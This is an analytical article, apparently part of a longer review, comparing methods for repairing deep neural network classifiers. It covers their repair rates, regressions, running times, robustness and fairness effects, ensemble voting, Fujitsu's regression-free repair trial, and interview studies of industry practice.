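| What the method does | Usable results | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Relative change in accuracy |
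|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains the whole network | 25 of 30 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Changes selected neurons | 32 of 40 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Changes or adds to layers | 6 of 10 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

Retraining has the best repair rate, but the averages leave out five networks that were corrupted during repair, all by retraining methods. Editable Training, which trains a network so that engineers can easily correct it later, corrupted three of the five networks it was tested on. An engineer who tried retraining methods on a new network would therefore do worse on average than the first row indicates.

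The last row is based on only six results from two methods, and one of those results accounts for more than half of the 0.94 per cent. It comes from 3M-DNN, which looks for the smallest change that a verifier will accept. This method broke 3.24 per cent of all outputs when it repaired the face network, but none on digits or CIFAR-10.

The two rates are shares of different totals, so the net benefit of repair is much smaller than 14.82 per cent fixed against 1.94 per cent broken suggests. By the break-even rule, repair at those rates improves accuracy only if the network was wrong more than 13 per cent of the time before repair, an error rate few people would accept in a network that drives a car. However, the averages mix good and bad networks, and regressions were rarer in the good one. On digits, the retraining methods broke between 0.25 and 0.53 per cent of outputs.

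You et al. also counted how often a method fixed more than 5 per cent of errors without lowering accuracy. Only 11 of the 63 usable results met this modest standard. Retraining met it in 10 of 25 results, and the other methods combined met it in 1 of 38.

### Fixes against new errors

The methods that fixed the most errors generally also introduced the most new ones. Editable Training fixed 36.49 per cent of the errors on CIFAR-10S but introduced new errors on 12.39 per cent of all the test pictures. The network had been wrong on about 3,446 of 10,000 pictures, so the repair fixed roughly 1,257 errors and introduced 1,239 new ones. The repair took 323 hours of computing and left the network about as accurate as before, but with different mistakes.

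The same trade-off appears among methods that change selected neurons. The original CIFAR-10 network got 689 of the 5,000 test pictures wrong. Converting the study's percentages into pictures gives these results:

| Method | Pictures fixed | Pictures broken | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | 135 | 368 | 36 minutes |
| NeuRecover | 47 | 69 | 6 hours 27 minutes |
| Arachne | 37 | 38 | 19 minutes |
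| VERE | 4 | 3 | 4 minutes |
| GenMuNN | 0 | 0 | 38 hours 50 minutes |

I-REPAIR, which retrains only the weights that most affect the failures, has by far the highest repair rate in this table but also does the most damage. VERE, which uses a verifier to limit its changes, and GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, did not harm accuracy because they changed almost nothing. Arachne fixed only 5.4 per cent of the errors, far below the rate its inventors reported for repairing one kind of error at a time.

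Running times ranged from 13 seconds to nearly two weeks on a machine with two graphics cards. Changing layers took at most a few minutes. Apricot took 227 hours on CIFAR-10 because it trains 20 extra copies of the network. On ImageNet, repairs took between about two hours and six days.

### Larger networks

Apricot fixed over 70 per cent of the errors on handwritten digits and raised accuracy by 1.18 per cent. On CIFAR-10S it fixed only 2.62 per cent of the errors and lowered accuracy by 0.66 per cent. It corrupted five networks, including the ImageNet one. On ImageNet, Arachne searched for nearly eight hours and fixed about 24 of some 7,075 misclassified photographs, but it made the network misclassify about 28 others that it had previously classified correctly.

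You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better. They may well be right, but they can't separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty, because they tested only one network on each dataset. They also measure size by the number of layers. By that measure, DenseNet121 is the largest of the five networks, but it has only about eight million weights, far fewer than VGG19, which Tao et al. repaired.

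*Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023) compared tools that correct a network's design and training settings, such as how fast it learns, instead of its weights. None did well on larger networks. Picking new settings at random produced a statistically significant improvement in 33 of 52 cases, compared with 36 for the best tool and 27 for AutoTrainer, the only tool built specifically for repair.

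The ICSE comparison would have been more useful if its 16 methods had included plain further training on the failures, which can beat provable repair when its settings are right. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 14.82 per cent repair rate comes from the methods' ideas and how much from more training and more pictures.

The study also differs from the cases that motivate repair. It includes no driving system, and its face network only sorted single faces into two classes rather than searching for a face in a gallery. None of its networks approaches the size of the largest models now in use. You et al. leave video, text and newer designs to future work.

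### Effects on robustness and fairness

You et al. tested whether repair makes networks easier to attack, which accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't show. They measured how often adversarial examples, made with changes of limited size, turned right answers into wrong ones. After repair with Apricot, the attack's success rate fell by about 70 per cent on digits, to 23 per cent, and by a similar proportion on CIFAR-10. It rose by about 7 per cent on faces, to 92 per cent, and slightly on CIFAR-10S. HUDD, one of the better methods for accuracy, made networks easier to attack in every case.

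The paper recommends Apricot and Editable Training where robustness matters, and gives autonomous driving as an example. This advice seems doubtful because both methods corrupted the ImageNet network, the only one in the study that sorts ordinary photographs into many classes, and Editable Training's robustness results come from the two networks it didn't corrupt.

The researchers measured fairness on the two datasets that had suitable groups of pictures. They compared two groups and averaged the gaps in their true positive and false positive rates. On faces, where the groups differ by race, the average gap before repair was 0.0202 on a scale from 0 to 1. INNER, which adjusts the features that neurons respond to, reduced it to 0.0134, while 3M-DNN increased it to 0.0291. These are a relative decrease of 34 per cent and a relative increase of 44 per cent, but both changes are smaller than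 one percentage point.

The groups in CIFAR-10S are colour and greyscale pictures, so a smaller gap between them is evidence about camera conditions more than about people. Neither dataset tests for unequal false match rates like those in the British police software.

### Letting the old and new networks vote

You et al. suggest limiting these side effects by keeping the original network and combining its output with the repaired one's. The simplest version, soft voting, averages the two networks' scores.

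Suppose the original network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian", and the repaired network gives her only 0.4. The average is 0.65, so voting prevents a regression. If the original network gives another pedestrian 0.1 and the repaired network gives her 0.6, the average is 0.35, and voting undoes the fix. Voting preserves the original network's confident outputs, including its confident mistakes, which are the mistakes a threshold is least likely to stop.

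Hard voting uses the label that most networks output. With only two networks, any disagreement is a tie, and the label from the more confident network is used. Confidence scores from different networks may not be comparable, so the other versions estimate how much to trust each network. Two of them disturb the input or switch off random units and measure how much the output changes. Another rescales the confidence scores using pictures with known labels.

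The researchers tried all five versions on five repaired networks and reported similar trends. They show the results for one, the face network after Apricot's repair, in which 1.92 per cent of all outputs had gone from right to wrong. Regressions, unfairness and vulnerability to attack all decreased, and accuracy stayed fairly high. They chart these results without exact figures, and they don't discuss how many of Apricot's fixes remained after the vote, which matters most to anyone who wanted the repair. Voting also means running two networks on every input, which may be a problem in a car that has a fraction of a second to react.

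### Fujitsu's attempt to break nothing

A company's customers may not accept any regressions. Researchers at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, report that many of its customers aren't computing experts and may expect a network to meet the same standard as ordinary software. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tested whether repair could meet that standard. Several of the researchers had helped develop NeuRecover, so they had no obvious reason to make repair look bad.

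The team trained a network to sort pictures of cars into seven classes, using 10,186 images that Fujitsu had collected with security uses in mind. NeuRecover needs a copy of the network from late in training, but nobody had kept one, so the team used a simpler version of the method that changes weights that strongly affect the failures but have little effect on correct outputs.

The comparison covered three tasks. The first was to repair errors on partly hidden cars, the second was to repair errors on cars seen from the front or back, and the third was to repair errors on those same views after they had become much more common than in training. The comparison included 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each. In the strictest settings, a candidate repair scored zero if it caused an error on even one picture from a sample that the model had previously gotten right.

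For the partly hidden cars, the repairs kept overall accuracy from falling but broke some correct outputs. For the front and back views, they avoided both problems, but accuracy barely improved, and even less when the mix of pictures had changed. Repairs that broke no correct outputs in either the training or the test data fixed very few errors, typically none or one. Some of the repaired networks had almost the same weights as the original.

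That is a very poor result for 660 runs, and it may still slightly overstate how well the methods work. This is because the researchers searched for settings by hand, reported the cases with the fewest regressions on the test pictures, and counted regressions only within the type of picture they were repairing.

Such a search can easily go wrong. In one case, the team doubled the sample of correct pictures from 500 to 1,000, expecting fewer regressions, but got more. The score included the share of the sample that stayed correct, multiplied by 6, so doubling the sample halved the penalty for breaking one picture from 6/500 = 0.012 to 6/1,000 = 0.006.

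Nakagawa and colleagues also found that the search favoured errors that were easy to fix or had many similar cases, because every fix counted equally. A rare failure such as Zoox's with smoke would come last, however dangerous. The researchers still see value in preventing regressions on known pictures, since a customer may want assurance that a fault the company has already fixed won't return.

### What engineers use

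There is little evidence that companies use these methods in products, and Fujitsu's case study was an internal trial. The claim by You and colleagues that industry does not adopt them comes from *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an interview study by some of the same researchers. It covered 22 developers from various fields and was mainly about how they test systems that keep changing, not how they repair them. The developers' difficulties included regressions, differences between a system's behaviour in tests and in use, and collecting test data.

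The later paper takes two reasons from the study: doubts about inconsistent tests and fear of side effects. Both look sensible in light of the comparison, although 22 people are too few to represent an industry. Other interviews had similar results. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn and Yang gave 18 practitioners a scenario about failures in a computer vision model and found that they generally did not rely on tools from research.

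Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, report four interviews from an ongoing study. All four interviewees were academic researchers, and one also had industry experience. That researcher had found that a network was bad at identifying names that sounded like they came from a certain ethnic group, so they collected more data with such names and retrained the network. Another interviewee liked the idea of a single tool for testing, debugging and repair but thought it would be hard to maintain as data and uses changed.

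These studies cannot establish how carmakers or face recognition vendors repair their models. One could be repairing selected weights without telling anyone. But a company with its own data and computers can do what that interviewee did, and the ICSE comparison suggests it would have little reason to prefer most of the specialised methods.
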